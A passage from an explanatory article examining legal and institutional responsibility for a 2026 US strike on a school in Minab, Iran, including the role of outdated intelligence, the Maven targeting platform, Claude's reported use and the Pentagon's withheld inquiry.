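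These accounts agree that the intelligence was old, but officials have disagreed about how much the software mattered. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was unlikely to have been caused by new technology and was probably a common human mistake. By September, Bloomberg's sources were saying that staff had trusted Maven too much. Both can be true if people made the bad entry and the software passed it on to others who assumed it had been checked. But all of these officials may have had a reason to direct attention towards another office or a machine.

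David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Nothing in Bloomberg's account suggests that Maven ordered the attack. But even if a person approved it, that would not show that they had checked whether the target was right.

The UN mission also found that the US had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. Planners may have believed both that the building was military and that the commander was inside. These beliefs need different checks because a building's use changes over years, while a person's whereabouts change within hours.

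### Whether it was a crime

The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime, a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. It concluded that the missile hit the building it was aimed at and that the US acted recklessly, "being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News report carried by Global Issues, describes the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks. EconoTimes instead quotes the mission as citing the crime of making a civilian object the target.

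President Trump said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. In September the White House called the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, unserious, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Even if Trump's remark is true, it does not answer the mission's accusation that the United States was reckless. Lawfare similarly argues that calling the strike a mistake does not remove responsibility for it.

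Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it in cases about attacks on civilians, but the International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge. Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to that court. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, failing to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of the required state of mind. The institute thinks the failure at Minab was so obvious that the people responsible would struggle to deny that they accepted the risk.

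The Pentagon has previously taken a narrower view of criminal responsibility. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The military disciplined 16 of its members but brought no criminal charges, and said the attack was not a war crime because nobody had meant to hit a hospital. But an American court-martial can convict a service member of dereliction of duty for negligence alone.

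### Who could answer for Minab

Minab is a poor example of the responsibility gap. In the officials' accounts, the main error was an old database entry, a familiar danger in targeting that has nothing to do with a learning system behaving unpredictably. If CNN's sources are right, people inside the military warned about it. The knowledge needed to prevent the strike existed, but apparently no one who had it could change the target list.

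A Tomahawk crew fires at coordinates that someone else supplies and can't see the building, so it would be unfair to blame the crew for an error in the target list. The officers who prepared the coordinates had a better chance of noticing the error. Just Security says they used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency without checking it against current images. Elish would also expect these officers to take the blame. How much they deserve depends on how much time they had and whether anyone had told them that Maven would not check the data for them.

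Commanders who heard the warnings and went ahead would bear more blame than anyone who failed to notice the old entry. The law of war requires feasible precautions, so it matters how long rechecking would have taken. If an analyst needs ten minutes to compare a target's entry with a recent satellite image, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours for a team of 20. That is a long time in the middle of a battle but very little for an opening day that planners can prepare in advance. However, the claim that commanders ignored warnings comes from anonymous sources, and a court would need the messages themselves.

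The Defense Intelligence Agency runs both the old target database and its delayed replacement. When Bloomberg asked about the flaws, the agency did not address them directly and pointed to its analysts' thorough work, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The analyst who recorded the change in 2019 seems to have done the job properly. Whoever knew the two systems were not connected and had the authority to connect them has more to explain.

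Testers could have found out what Maven's users wrongly expected of it, for example by putting 50 sites with outdated entries into an exercise and counting how many the headquarters caught. If the staff left the checking to Maven and Maven did not check, they would have caught hardly any. No public record shows whether anyone ran such a trial. If nobody asked for one, the officials who decided what to test before the platform spread to every regional command are more at fault than the testers.

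**The developers.** Palantir's statement makes three claims. The company can reasonably disclaim responsibility for the data, since the military collected and maintained it. Whether it had a duty to detect flaws depends on its contract and on what its staff and training materials led users to expect, neither of which is public. Even if the software did not cause the strike, as Palantir claims, it could have made the strike more likely. A platform that put a site on a recommended list without showing how old the intelligence was could mislead users even if it worked as specified. It is not clear what Maven displayed in this case. Targeting experts have since proposed automatic comparisons with public maps, which would flag mismatches for a person to examine.

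The military was using Anthropic's Claude alongside Maven. The New York Times reported that Claude helped identify points of interest for intelligence officers but did not directly create targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026). A company that can't see how the military uses its model can do little to foresee or control a particular strike, but it is still answerable for what it told the military about the model's reliability.

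Defense Secretary Hegseth answers politically for staffing in his department, including cuts to its teams for reducing civilian harm, whoever first proposed them. Kalinin writes, citing Bloomberg, that the Pentagon cut these teams by about 90 per cent. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no one on it had reviewed the site before the strike. A defence secretary doesn't pick individual targets, but he does decide how many people are available to check them. Whether the cuts caused the deaths is less certain, because a full team might also have relied on the old entry.

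The case against the United States as a state is stronger than the public case against any individual, because investigators need to show only that American forces carried out the strike and broke the law in doing so, not which office made the decisive mistake. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The UN mission called for full compensation for the victims. By September the administration had neither directly accepted responsibility nor offered to pay.

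### The unpublished inquiry

ifeng's *五角大楼调查人员* (2026), a Chinese account of the investigation, reports that some people in the Pentagon knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to officials involved in the internal inquiry. A general from outside Central Command led an independent investigation that began in March and sent its findings to the command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was due to the need to examine mistakes that went back years.

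That is a legitimate reason for some delay, but military leaders had also not ordered a standard intelligence review by early July. CNN's sources said analysts almost always do one soon after a notable strike. One source said the review could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when an assessment of earlier strikes on Iran contradicted the president.

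Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a release date by the 26th. Two days after Crow's letter, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November (see also Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). After the Kunduz attack, by contrast, the Pentagon published a redacted report in less than seven months.

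Boothby (2026) argues in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that a proper inquiry should examine all available information, whatever its classification, including mission records and video from the time. For a strike that involved AI, those records should include what Maven displayed about the school, how old the entry appeared to be, how long each person looked at it and who had received the warnings. Investigators can use secret material without publishing all of it. But CNN's sources said that Central Command had given only a few officers access even to the interviews with those involved, while other commanders who could have learned from them were still launching strikes on Iran.
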